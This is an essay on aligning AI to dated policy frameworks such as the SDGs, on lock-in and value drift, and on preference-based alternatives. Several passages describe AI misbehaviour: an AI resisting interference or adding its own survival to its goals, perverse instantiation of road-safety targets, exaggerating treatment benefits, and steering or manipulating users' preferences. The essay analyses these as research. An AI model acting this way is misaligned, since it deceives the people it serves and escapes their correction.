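# Dated policy frameworks as AI value targets and the risk of locking in one era's consensus

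## Policy frameworks as a source of values for AI

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 aims, from ending poverty to conserving the oceans, that United Nations member states adopted in 2015 and pledged to meet by 2030. Some writers want AI systems to take their values from the SDGs or from another text that governments have agreed on. Ziesche, in *Potential Synergies Between The United Nations Sustainable Development Goals…* (2018), proposed using the SDGs this way as an interim measure.

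The Goals have an end date, but AI systems trained on them may stay in use after it. Suppose a developer trains a system in 2027 to prefer whatever advances the Goals. If a ministry still uses it in 2031 to rank spending proposals, the system will rank them by aims that governments set in 2015 and meant to have achieved by then. Those aims could persist even after the ministry scraps the system, because developers can train new models on the output of old ones. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found researchers moving from human raters towards synthetic data and language models that act as judges. If the 2027 system grades the answers used to train a 2031 system, the newer system picks up the 2015 goals indirectly, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should.

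This problem can arise with any dated framework, not only the SDGs. A dated framework is an agreed policy document that sets out goals or norms as of a given year. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is another example, and it has no end date.

### The Goals and what lies under them

The Sustainable Development Goals are set out in *Transforming our world* (2015), a UN General Assembly resolution that took effect on 1 January 2016 and covers fifteen years. The Assembly adopted it on 25 September 2015 without a vote, so its adoption does not show that all 193 member states endorsed every line.

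The 17 goals are divided into 169 targets, and the UN tracks progress on the targets with statistics called indicators. Ziesche gave the number of indicators as 232 in 2018. Goal 3, for example, is healthy lives and well-being for all. One of its targets, 3.6, is to halve the number of deaths and injuries from road accidents by 2020, and Indicator 3.6.1 is the death rate from road injuries. The indicator leaves out everyone who survives a crash, and because it is a rate, it can fall in a growing population while the number of deaths rises. A road safety official can allow for this. An AI system that learned from the indicator alone would pursue a different aim from one that learned from the target, yet both developers could truthfully claim to have given their system the SDGs.

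Many of the targets are vaguer than this one. Ziesche cites a 2015 scientific review that rated 49 of the 169 targets as well developed, 91 as needing to be more specific, and 29 as needing significant work.

The Goals have no legal force. Governments defined the targets as "aspirational and global" and agreed that each would set its own national targets according to its circumstances. That is sensible diplomacy, but it gives developers less guidance than they might hope for, because an AI that works across borders would need an interpretation of the text that no assembly has adopted.

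### Value targets and where they come from

A value target is the set of goals, principles or preferences that developers train or instruct an AI system to serve. These can come from various sources, but in most research they come from people's preferences. Preference-based alignment means training an AI on what people choose, approve or say they want. Typically, a model writes two answers to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one picked.

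*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the doctrine behind this practice in order to criticise it. Under this doctrine, an AI aligned to one person acts to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and an AI aligned to many people does the same for their combined preferences. Even proponents admit several difficulties. People disagree, and it is unclear how to combine their preferences. Some people want to harm others. Preferences are also hard to infer from behaviour, and they change.

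Smart and colleagues found that 82% of the 94 papers they reviewed used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% started from principles. They count human rights declarations as principles, so a policy framework would belong in the 9%. The 82% figure is probably too high for the field as a whole, because they drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in the title. Still, the imbalance is large. Smart and colleagues also found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values.

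Unlike a store of preferences, an agreed document is something people can read. They can cite a target by number and argue about whether a system has respected it. The document also has known authors. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect that developers of powerful assistants will keep being asked "Who gave you the right to decide?", and a developer who has adopted a text from the General Assembly can at least begin to answer.

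One can reject preferences as a source of AI values without replacing them with a UN document. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people's preferences often damage the societies that hold them. They would train AI to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would leave room for differences of value within those limits. Their proposal doesn't require any government's agreement, but like a policy framework, it sets a standard that stays fixed when opinion changes, which is the feature that matters for lock-in.

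It would be a mistake to think that only documents go out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe how a personal assistant keeps track of its user with a simple rule:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

Here V is what the user values at time t, M is the assistant's model of those values, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how fast the assistant learns. At each step, the updated model gives a weight of 1 − λ to the old model and λ to the user's current values. If λ is 0.1 and the user's values change suddenly and permanently, the old values still carry about 35% of the weight in the model ten steps later (0.9 to the tenth power). If λ is zero, the model never changes, as happens when a system follows a fixed text or when its developer collected ratings in 2023 and never collected more.

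Researchers seem to neglect how values change over time. Smart and colleagues classed 53% of the papers they reviewed as treating values as static, explicitly or implicitly. That figure is unreliable, because any two of their readers agreed on this item only about half the time, hardly better than chance. But the disagreement suggests that many papers are unclear about whether they treat values as static.

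### Drift, lock-in and progress

Value drift is change in what people value over time, for better, for worse or at random. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) notes that moral attitudes on many issues have shifted within a few decades, so humanity's moral development is probably not over. It warns that if people develop strong AI and do not then take the time to think their values through, whichever value systems are "lying around" may spread into the future.

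That outcome is a form of lock-in, which means a set of values becomes so entrenched that later people cannot, in practice, change it. A rule may be locked in even if every government on earth could repeal it by acting together.

Other writers define lock-in more narrowly. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs holds "a dominant and persistent position" while the alternatives dwindle. The paper's mathematical model treats it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, specifically an estimate of an unknown quantity, which can be right or wrong. Because this definition concerns what people believe, it doesn't cover a world in which nearly everyone has come to reject the values their AI systems run on, but nobody manages to replace the systems. The broader definition does cover this, and it is the most important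 case for a dated framework, whose wording can stay in force after the people who believed in it have gone.

Moral progress is an improvement in values or norms. The usual example, also used in *ProgressGym* (2024), is the abolition of slavery. Calling a change an improvement requires a standard, and philosophers disagree about what supplies it. Moral realists hold that there are facts about right and wrong, and that people make progress when their views come closer to those facts. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist and base the standard on human attitudes, such as what people would endorse after careful reflection. On either view, survey evidence that values have changed is not enough by itself to establish that they have improved.

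Because of that difficulty, it helps to judge a change in values by how it came about. A value change is legitimate if it happens in a way the people concerned could endorse, as when they give up an opinion after hearing the arguments against it. If a chatbot flatters them out of the opinion over several months, the change is not legitimate, even if the new opinion is better. The drawback of this test is that a population can reason together openly and still adopt worse values, and the change would count as legitimate.

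### Expiry, error and unchangeability

People who worry about AI and dated policy frameworks often conflate three problems: a document can expire, a document can be wrong, and a system can be impossible to change. Each can occur without the others.

A goal can still matter after its target date passes. Target 3.6 expired in 2020, but reducing road deaths remained important. The eight Millennium Development Goals, which preceded the SDGs, expired in 2015 with some off track, particularly those on maternal and child health. Governments recommitted to them in the resolution that created the SDGs. But expiry does leave a gap in a system's instructions. From 2021 on, a system tasked with halving road deaths by 2020 has no deadline and no guidance about whether to stop, continue, or aim for a further halving.

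A framework's content can be wrong to different degrees. Target 1.1 is to end extreme poverty, "currently measured as people living on less than $1.25 a day". The drafters wrote "currently" because they expected the measure to change. An AI that learned the figure as fixed would still count someone living on $1.30 a day as out of extreme poverty after the line had risen. In this case the aim is sound and only the measure is out of date. Target 8.5 is a harder case. It calls for full and productive employment for all women and men, which Ziesche suspects may be neither realistic nor worthwhile once technology has advanced far enough. If he is right, the aim itself is mistaken, though it wasn't immoral to adopt it. A framework can also contain moral errors, like those of societies that accepted slavery. An end date doesn't protect against any of these errors, because a text can be wrong from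 the day it is signed.

Whether an AI's values can be changed depends on the AI system and the people and institutions around it, much more than on the document the values came from. A developer who can retrain a model next month, and has reason to, can tolerate a rather bad text. But an end date in the text does not change a model that has already learned from it. Someone has to notice that the date has passed, have the authority and means to change the system, and want to do so.

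The most obvious disaster is a system that follows a wrong text and that nobody can change. Locking in a right text looks harmless, but the people living under such a system could not act if they discovered that the text was wrong after all. Even readers who think the SDGs are a good list, as most probably do, have a reason to care whether people can replace them.

### Three positions and where they part

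One position is that AI should follow the text governments have agreed on until they agree on another. A second is that AI should follow what people value now and change as they change. A third is that AI should be built to learn from moral change itself, taking account of how earlier generations came to correct their views.

Some of the disagreement is about how often agreed texts have contained serious moral errors. Holding an AI to one of these texts for a decade or two does little harm if such errors have been rare, but a lot if most of the texts look bad two generations later. In that case, there is no obvious reason to think the consensus of 2015 is an exception.

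The risk of lock-in also depends heavily on revision rules, which set out who may change a value target, when, and how. Defenders of the agreed text can accept every example of past error and reply that governments amend and replace their documents, whatever the talks on a successor to the SDGs produce. The strength of that reply depends on how well the rules work in practice, and AI systems that learned from the old document would still need to be updated.

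Governments have always had trouble changing treaties, so the difficulty of revising a policy framework is an objection to using it for AI only if AI makes it harder to revise than it would be on paper. This could happen because many systems have absorbed the framework, or because those systems influence the people who would revise it.

That last possibility is awkward for the second position too. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an assistant that learns its user's preferences while also shaping them may end up holding her to what she used to think. Critics of a fixed framework therefore have to show that it would hold back moral progress more than the preferences they would replace it with, which may drift in a bad direction or hardly change at all.

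## The case for aligning AI to an agreed framework

Anyone who builds an AI to serve human values has to decide which values those are, and people disagree. The political philosopher John Rawls thought that reasonable people would keep disagreeing about how to live, however long they argued. If he was right, even a developer who had found the true moral theory could not expect everyone to accept it, and would end up imposing it on those who didn't. It seems more promising to look for aims that people with different beliefs already agree on. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are an obvious candidate, because governments with very different religions and politics accepted them.

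### Ziesche's proposal

Ziesche offers the SDGs as a partial answer to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the value-loading problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue human goals. An AI won't take road deaths into account, for example, unless someone designs it to. Bostrom listed eight methods, and Ziesche chose the most direct, explicit representation, in which programmers write the goals into the system instead of having it infer them from people's behavior.

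To align an AI with human values, programmers need a list of goals that is universal, so that it doesn't serve some people at the expense of others, and specific enough for a machine to act on. Ziesche argues that the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) do fairly well on both counts, because every member state agreed to them and their targets have indicators.

Both claims need qualifying, but Ziesche's argument can still hold because it is comparative. He says the SDGs are the closest thing to a list of common human goals that exists, not that they are correct or complete. Pointing to a vague target or a reluctant government doesn't refute this. A critic needs a better list that governments have already accepted, because Ziesche thinks time is short.

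Ziesche shares the physicist Max Tegmark's worry that an AI weak enough to control may be too limited to understand human goals, and that by the time it understands them it may be too powerful to correct. An imperfect list of those goals that is ready in time would then be more useful than a perfect one that comes too late. This is why Ziesche calls his proposal an interim heuristic and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

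Current language models can explain the purpose of a target on road deaths, and developers still routinely retrain them, so models came to understand such goals before developers lost control of them. That makes a stopgap less urgent than it seemed in 2018. It also makes the SDGs much easier to give a model as goals, since a developer can now state a goal in ordinary language and train the model to follow it.

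### Two bad ways to halve road deaths

Ziesche illustrates the proposal with target 3.6, which covers road accidents. Programmers would tell the AI that road accidents are bad and that it must prefer actions that don't cause any.

An AI that followed a road safety target literally could destroy every motor vehicle or confine everyone to their homes. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies the wording of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The officials who drafted the target didn't rule out either solution because nobody reading it would have considered them. People use a great deal of unstated knowledge to understand a sentence about road safety, and a programmer would have to supply that knowledge to the AI.

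Better statistics would not have prevented this. Either solution would count as a success under the indicator for target 3.6, the death rate. Ziesche considers the indicators a strength of the SDGs because they make the targets specific, but an AI can learn from an indicator only how people will measure success, not which ways of succeeding are acceptable.

A defender can reply that nobody proposes giving an AI target 3.6 alone. Ziesche wants the AI to have the whole set, and other targets count against both solutions. One calls for safe and affordable transport for all, and target 8.5 calls for full employment, which would be hard to achieve with everyone shut indoors. This is a good reply to the extreme cases, but it is less helpful for ordinary conflicts between targets, because the text doesn't specify how many injuries are worth accepting for a better bus service.

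The other targets also restrain an AI only weakly if they are vague. The 2015 review that Ziesche cites rated fewer than a third of all the targets as well developed, and a common fault was the lack of a number. Ziesche's example is target 13.b, on promoting "mechanisms for raising capacity" for climate planning in the poorest countries and small island states, and it is hard to say what an AI would have to do to violate it.

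He proposes writing a second version of the targets for machines, with the missing context spelled out. This might work technically, but it undermines the argument for using the SDGs, because governments agreed only to the short version. The more context programmers add, the more the AI's goals come from the programmers, whose additions no assembly has approved.

Language models have eased the problem, since they learn much of the missing context from human writing. A current model would probably suggest speed cameras and helmet laws before house arrest, but milder versions of the same error are still possible. Suppose the ministry that ranks spending proposals by the SDGs receives a plan to close a dangerous mountain road. The closure would reduce road deaths, so a system that gave target 3.6 too much weight would recommend it, even if the village at the end of the road lost its only route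 to a hospital. An official might well miss the harm, because the recommendation looks reasonable.

Ziesche also concedes that human values change, as they did over slavery, and expects the goals that follow 2030 to be different. Some problems will have gone away, as when a disease dies out, and new ones will have appeared that nobody foresaw. Values may also have changed, perhaps even on full employment. He therefore wants an AI that accepts new goals from people, treating the SDGs as means to human wellbeing. But he also worries about an AI that changes its goals by itself, for example by adding its own survival to the list. Its designers would have to let people change its goals while preventing it from changing them itself.

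### Rights as limits

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) proposes, roughly, using an agreed text to define rights that an AI must respect whatever its goals are. Such an AI would have to reject both of Ziesche's perverse solutions, because confining everyone to their homes would violate their right to liberty and destroying their cars would violate their right to property.

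Bajgar and Horenovsky would hold AI systems only to negative rights, which protect people from interference, such as the rights to life and property. They leave out positive rights, which entitle people to something, such as an education. They see no reason why every AI should have to provide healthcare or pensions, which they regard as the state's job, but every AI can refrain from killing people or taking their property. Their proposal doesn't specify what an AI should aim for. They describe it as minimalist, using the philosopher Gabriel's distinction between minimalist alignment, which only tries to avoid unsafe outcomes, and maximalist alignment, which tries to get the most value out of AI. Gabriel had already suggested human rights as one possible basis for alignment, and Bajgar and Horenovsky set out how it might work in practice.

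A phrase such as "the right to security of person" is too abstract for a machine to apply. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore define an action as respecting human rights if a particular system of adjudication would judge that it does. The AI would have to predict that judgment. It would learn from thousands of past cases to identify which rights a plan affects, whether the plan interferes with them, and whether the law would excuse the interference. It would then discard plans that it expected a court to rule against. People would need to bring only a small minority of cases before the actual court, and its rulings would be used as the correct answers in training.

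Almost any action carries some risk of harm, so an AI that refused all risk could do nothing. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore propose attaching a large but finite penalty to a rights violation and letting the AI weigh it against a plan's benefits. Suppose the penalty is £50 million and a plan is worth £20,000. If the plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating someone's rights, the expected penalty is £5,000 and the AI goes ahead. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected penalty is £500,000 and the AI drops the plan. Bajgar and Horenovsky also say that an AI should never violate rights in pursuit of its goals, but with this penalty it would go ahead with a plan worth £1 billion even if a violation were certain. To prevent that, the penalty would have to exceed anything the AI could gain, or there would have to be a separate ban on plans above a certain level of risk.

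Bajgar and Horenovsky choose rights over human values in general because they think governments could agree on them. People can accept the same protection for different reasons, one because life is sacred and another because safety is good for trade. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Bajgar and Horenovsky note that practically every country protects life, physical integrity and property to some extent, and they cite a review of 84 sets of AI principles in which 60 included avoiding harm and 47 included privacy. They add that even an authoritarian government, which may not want its own powers limited, does not want dangerous machines violating rights in its streets.

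This last argument is persuasive for AI that acts on its own but much less so for AI that a government directs. Bajgar and Horenovsky set aside military and other security uses, where many of the hardest disputes would arise. The review of AI principles is also weak evidence, since 60 documents can all oppose harm but define it differently. A court could settle what counts as harm, but no court has authority over AI worldwide, and Bajgar and Horenovsky offer only an early sketch of how governments might set one up.

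### Standards for different kinds of AI

Even with rights as limits, it may be a mistake to look for one list that suits every AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that each system should follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For example, a driverless car should follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should help its user without harming other people. On this view, target 3.6, which concerns the world's road deaths, doesn't give the car's designers the rules they need about speed and right of way.

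The case for negotiation is largely practical. Building a single AI to serve humanity's combined preferences would require an exceptionally benevolent developer, but companies answer to investors and governments. Self-interested parties can still agree on limits that leave them all better off. A limited set of rules is also easier for an AI to learn than the preferences of billions of people, and the public can debate the rules without examining every detail of how the system was trained.

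Negotiated standards can also protect people whom a majority would ignore. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. A developer who counted preferences equally would allow this, but a negotiated standard might give the copyright holders a veto. The paper's contractualist reasoning supports this veto because it depends on whether anyone affected could reasonably reject a rule.

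Negotiations can fail. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that an AI could then follow the standards the parties would have agreed on. Each party could also run its own system where that system barely affects anyone else. The first suggestion loses some of the appeal of an agreed text, because somebody has to work out what the parties would have said, and the people bound by the result cannot look up who accepted it or when. The second is sensible for a tool that plans holidays, but it doesn't help where one party's AI seriously harms others, which is where agreement matters most.

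### A floor that nobody negotiates

Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values can negotiate bad standards. They cite the World Values Survey, in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said it was never justifiable to take a bribe in the course of one's duties. If people there negotiated standards for an AI that helps with job applications, the result might accommodate bribery. But people who put up with bribes may still vote for a rule against them. Kazeev and Phan themselves describe tolerance of corruption as a rational response to bad institutions.

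They instead propose that the AI should solve the user's problem while meeting minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that negotiation cannot lower. It can always decline a request if it finds no acceptable way to help.

The order matters because patients are more likely to persist with a treatment if they are confident it will work. If developers graded an AI only on patients' health, it would learn to exaggerate how well treatments work. If the AI weighed honesty against health, a large enough benefit could justify lying. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a limit that no benefit can override. The AI may choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor would, but it may not say anything it internally represents as false.

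One objection is that this floor is a product of one culture, the post-Enlightenment West. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be judged against something other than popular opinion. For example, forecasting scores can show whether an AI is accurate, and testers can check whether the confidence it expresses matches its internal probabilities.

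The reply works well for accuracy but less well for lawfulness. Kazeev and Phan define lawfulness as support for predictable and evenly applied rules, so they do not have to defend every statute, but a government can apply an unjust law evenly. Some governments also require AI models to affirm particular claims. If a claim is false, an AI cannot both obey the law and remain honest, and Kazeev and Phan concede that a developer must then comply or leave the market.

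### What goes out of date first

These proposals would age at different rates. Goals with deadlines, like the SDGs, go out of date fastest because each target depends on so many facts. Target 3.6 has an aim, a quantity, a deadline and a measure, and any one of these can become obsolete while the others remain sound. A new vaccine or a cheap driverless taxi might make part of a target obsolete even if nobody's values changed.

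Undated rights last longer, partly because they are vague. The European Convention on Human Rights says that "everyone has the right to liberty and security of person", which contains no figures that could become outdated. Courts apply the words to situations that the drafters never imagined. But an AI of the kind Bajgar and Horenovsky describe learns what the words mean from past rulings. If developers train it on cases up to 2027, it will keep applying the 2027 interpretation after judges have changed theirs, and rereading the text will not reveal the problem. Bajgar and Horenovsky recognise this danger and want legislators and courts to be able to overrule obsolete training material. They also expect governments to add new rights, perhaps including rights for animals.

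A procedural floor should last longest. It regulates how an AI works and leaves its aims to others, and it refers to facts and laws that can change without anyone rewriting the floor. For example, "be accurate" meant saying there were nine planets in 2005 and eight in 2007, after astronomers reclassified Pluto. The AI still needs current information, but developers have commercial reasons to provide it. They may not have such reasons to update its moral aims. Kazeev and Phan would still publish numbered versions of the floor, give reasons for them, and let the people affected challenge them.

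The standards that last longest give an AI the least guidance on what to do. Honesty, lawfulness and respect for everyone's rights don't determine whether the ministry should build a clinic or a school. The SDGs at least include both health and education as goals.

This suggests combining them. An AI could take its aims from a dated text and pursue them only within limits set by rights and a procedural floor. Out-of-date aims would then waste money and miss opportunities, but they wouldn't lead to anyone being confined at home. The combination relies heavily on the limits being right, because they override every other goal. If a list of rights left out people or animals who deserved protection, the AI would have no reason to spare them.

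### Whether the SDGs are still a consensus

Ziesche wrote in 2018 that the SDGs were what all the UN's member states currently agreed on. That stopped being true on 4 March 2025. Besheer (2025) reported in *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena* that the United States voted that day against a General Assembly resolution on an international day of peaceful coexistence because it reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda, the plan that contains the SDGs. The American delegate, Edward Heartney, said his government "rejects and denounces" the SDGs and would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course. Global News' *U.S. rejects 2030 UN goals on ending poverty, tackling climate change* described this as one of the first times, if not the first, that any country had renounced the SDGs.

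Heartney's main complaint was about sovereignty. In the speech, as quoted by SDSN, a network that promotes sustainable development, he called the SDGs "a program of soft global governance" and said they had "lost at the ballot box". In a statement to the UN Commission on the Status of Women, the United States also objected to some of their content, complaining of "gender and climate ideology, which pervade the SDGs".

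The opposition continued when the United States called a vote on the strategic plan of UN-Habitat, the UN's programme for towns and cities, and voted no. The United States said in its *Explanation of Vote* (2025), delivered on 30 May, that the programme's assembly had failed to reach consensus on a substantive matter for the first time. At the General Assembly session that opened that September, the United States' *Explanation of vote* listed 16 disarmament committee resolutions from which the country dissociated itself in part because of wording on the SDGs, gender or the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement of 2024. The United States rejected "all references to SDGs".

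Few governments have followed. In July 2025, ministers at the UN's annual forum on the SDGs voted on a declaration that reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda. The United Nations' *Concluding High-level Political Forum, Member States Adopt Ministerial Declaration Reaffirming Unwavering Commitment* (2025) reports that 154 states voted in favour, the United States and Israel voted against, and Iran and Paraguay abstained. The other 35 of the 193 member states had no recorded vote. Support was lower on some individual paragraphs, including one on which 36 states abstained.

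The forum adopted its July 2026 declaration by acclamation. According to the *Summary report, 7–15 July 2026* (2026) from IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, delegates first voted to delete a reference to moving away from fossil fuels, and several states dissociated themselves from particular paragraphs. The adoption shows that governments can still agree on a text about the SDGs, at least if they remove some of what divides them. It isn't evidence that the United States has changed its mind, because acclamation doesn't record each government's position.

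Defenders of the SDGs can fairly say that support from 154 governments is extraordinary and that critics haven't produced a list with more. Ziesche's comparative argument therefore holds, though his claim of universality doesn't. Defenders might also drop the disputed targets and keep the rest, since the American statements don't argue against reducing road deaths or child mortality. But the disputes over gender and climate involve whole goals, and whoever decided what to remove would be writing a new framework that no assembly had adopted.

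The US withdrawal also matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. If one of them aligned its models to the SDGs, it would be adopting a programme its own government has denounced, and it could no longer tell American users that their government agrees to it.

Rights fared better than the SDGs in this episode. The speech in which Heartney rejected the SDGs, reproduced in Tooze's *Chartbook 377*, begins by affirming the freedoms of expression, association, peaceful assembly and religion, which are mostly negative rights. A government may not act on what it affirms, but the speech fits Bajgar and Horenovsky's expectation that states will agree more readily on what nobody may do to a person than on what the world should achieve. Ziesche expected the SDGs to need replacing in 2030 because values or circumstances would have changed, but they lost universal support in 2025,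 after an election in one country.

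## The case for following what people value now

The SDGs did not change when American voters elected a government that rejects them. People who want AI to follow current preferences see this as the flaw in using an agreed text. They hold that the people who live under an AI system should set its values, and should be able to change their minds without first persuading the rest of the General Assembly. In their view, delegates who met in 2015 have no right to decide for the people of 2031, some of whom were not yet born. Thomas Paine argued more generally in *Rights of Man* (1791) that each generation must be as free to act for itself as earlier ones were.

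The main source of this position in AI is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worries that people will write their goals down wrongly, rather than objecting, as Paine did, to the dead having authority over the living.

### Russell's account

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a standard model of AI in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell argues that this works for Go, but that in the real world people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine with a faulty objective would pursue it anyway and might act to stop anyone interfering. An AI with the SDGs as its built-in goals would be a standard-model machine, however good the SDGs are.

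Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles for designing AI. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them ultimately from human behaviour. Russell interprets behaviour broadly, to include commands, inaction, and even artefacts and social structures, so an agreed text could count as evidence of preferences. From the resolution that created the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), a machine could learn a good deal about what governments wanted in 2015 but rather less about what people want in 2031.

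The formal version is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one payoff but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with probabilities for what the person might want and revises them as it watches her act. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose the ministry's system is considering merging two rural schools. It estimates a 60% chance that local people would welcome the merger, worth +10, and a 40% chance that they would hate it, worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking first, and dropping the plan if people object, has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A system that was certain the merger was right would gain nothing by asking.

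The example assumes that people know what they want. If they gave the wrong answer more than 40% of the time, the system would do better to ignore them. Russell acknowledges that people often act against their own preferences. For example, the loser of a chess game made a bad move at some point, and a machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would infer that she wanted to lose.

Researchers usually account for such mistakes by assuming that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. In the standard formula, the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is how much the person expects to value the outcome and β is how reliably she picks the best option. If β is zero, she chooses at random. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2018 result that even a machine that favours simple explanations cannot infer from behaviour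 alone whether a person is pursuing what she wants or systematically pursuing the opposite. Somebody has to supply assumptions about how people go wrong, so the machine's estimate of their values never comes from their behaviour alone.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the assistance game in terms of decision theory. Like Russell, it starts from the view that robots should serve human preferences and have no goals of their own. This safety argument gives developers a strong reason to keep a machine open to correction, but the people who correct it could be citizens answering a survey or delegates amending a resolution. To justify preferring the citizens, one also needs something like Paine's argument.

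### A preference dataset has a date too

Russell says the main difference between his model and the standard one is that preference information flows from people to the machine at "run-time", while the machine is in use. Most preference-based training doesn't work this way. If developers collected raters' comparisons in 2026 and never collected more, the AI will still follow those raters' 2026 preferences when the ministry uses it in 2031. Such an AI is as dated as a system trained on the SDGs, and it is harder to check.

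Users tell a language model what they want each time they type, but only for the task at hand. A model trained in 2026 will plan a vegan menu for someone who became vegan in 2030. But it can't learn from her request how much weight to give to animals when another user asks for advice about farming, so it will fall back on its training. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also warns that a system which earns reward across many contexts has an incentive to steer its users towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

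To keep an AI up to date, a developer would have to continually collect preferences from the people who live under the system and ask them the right questions. Raters usually judge things like how well an answer follows the instructions, and a developer could repeat that question every year without noticing that public opinion on farming had changed. The developer would then have to decide how much weight to give older preferences, retrain and test the model, replace the copies already in use, and track down other models that had learned from the old one's output. When governments revise an agreed text, updating the AI takes most of the same engineering, but such revisions are rare and public.

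Small changes in how developers ask a question can also change the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared routes for a vehicle. Some were asked "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The experimenters hoped the second wording would make people think about where the vehicle ended up as well as what it gained on the way. It shifted people's answers, but towards a different pattern from the one intended. A developer who reworded its survey between 2026 and 2031 could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change in values.

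### Two weeks of kidney decisions

People also change their answers when the question stays the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including the number of dependent children, years of life gained, past violent crimes, alcohol use, and time on the waiting list. Participants completed up to five sessions, up to three days apart, over about two weeks at most. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

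Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The results cover only these 404, who were presumably more conscientious than the people who dropped out.

On average, participants changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when they found a case difficult, took many features into account, or thought for longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are more than random noise. But random lapses would also matter most in close cases, where little is needed to tip the decision, so the link with difficulty doesn't rule out noise. Some reversals must also have happened within a single session, when few people are likely to have revised their moral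 views.

There is better evidence that people changed how they weighed the features. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and found that models from sessions further apart agreed less. The correlation was weak (−0.12) but unlikely to be due to chance.

They then divided participants at the median on both measures, which left 147 people who were stable in both their answers and their models and 153 who were unstable in both. AI models trained on the participants' answers made more errors in predicting the unstable group. The gap was 16 percentage points for small neural networks trained on one person at a time and 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, though GPT-2 did worse for every group. Part of the gap was inevitable, because a person who answers the same question in different ways is hard to predict whatever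 the reason. It is more worrying that errors in predicting the unstable group grew as time passed after training, which happened with models trained on three of the four sessions that Keswani and colleagues tested.

A developer can't tell from these choices which changes to follow. Participants whose answers were stable came to rely more on the features they thought most important. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the developer should give more weight to their latest answers. Or they may have been getting tired, in which case it should use a training method that tolerates noise and perhaps trust the earlier answers more. The same problem arises for an assistant that updates its picture of the user at a rate λ. A high λ makes it copy her bad days, but lowering λ makes it slower to adjust when she has really changed her mind. Keswani and colleagues sensibly suggest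 asking people for their reasons, but tired people can still give reasons.

Two weeks of data can show roughly how often people disagree with themselves, but very little about moral change over decades. If 10% of people switch their choice from patient A to patient B and another 10% switch the other way, the population's view hasn't moved, whereas the rejection of slavery changed what most people thought. Much long-term change may not involve anyone changing their mind. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that a society's values shift as younger generations, raised in different conditions, replace older ones. A study that follows the same adults for two weeks cannot detect this. The adults in this study were also laypeople judging imaginary patients, and doctors making real decisions might be more consistent.

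Those who favor following people's current preferences needn't be very troubled by this study. Unstable answers are a reason to ask people more than once, and to ask about hard cases more often than easy ones. Delegates to an assembly may change their minds just as much, but the record wouldn't show it because an assembly records only one vote.

### When AI changes the preferences it follows

Fatigue and changes of mind would affect people's answers even without AI. But an AI that people use every day may also affect what they want. Russell saw this as a difficulty for his own proposal. If preferences change with experience, it isn't clear whether a machine built in 2022 should satisfy the preferences its user has in 2022, those she will have in 2035, or some average of the two. The machine might also gradually make her preferences easier to satisfy, much as propaganda can make people content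 with those in power.

Earlier papers had pointed out that a system rewarded for satisfying people's future preferences would try to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) formalized this problem and provided a general way to compare the possible remedies. In the usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions, a single reward function scores every action. The paper adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The same action may then score well by one reward function and badly by another, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one should count.

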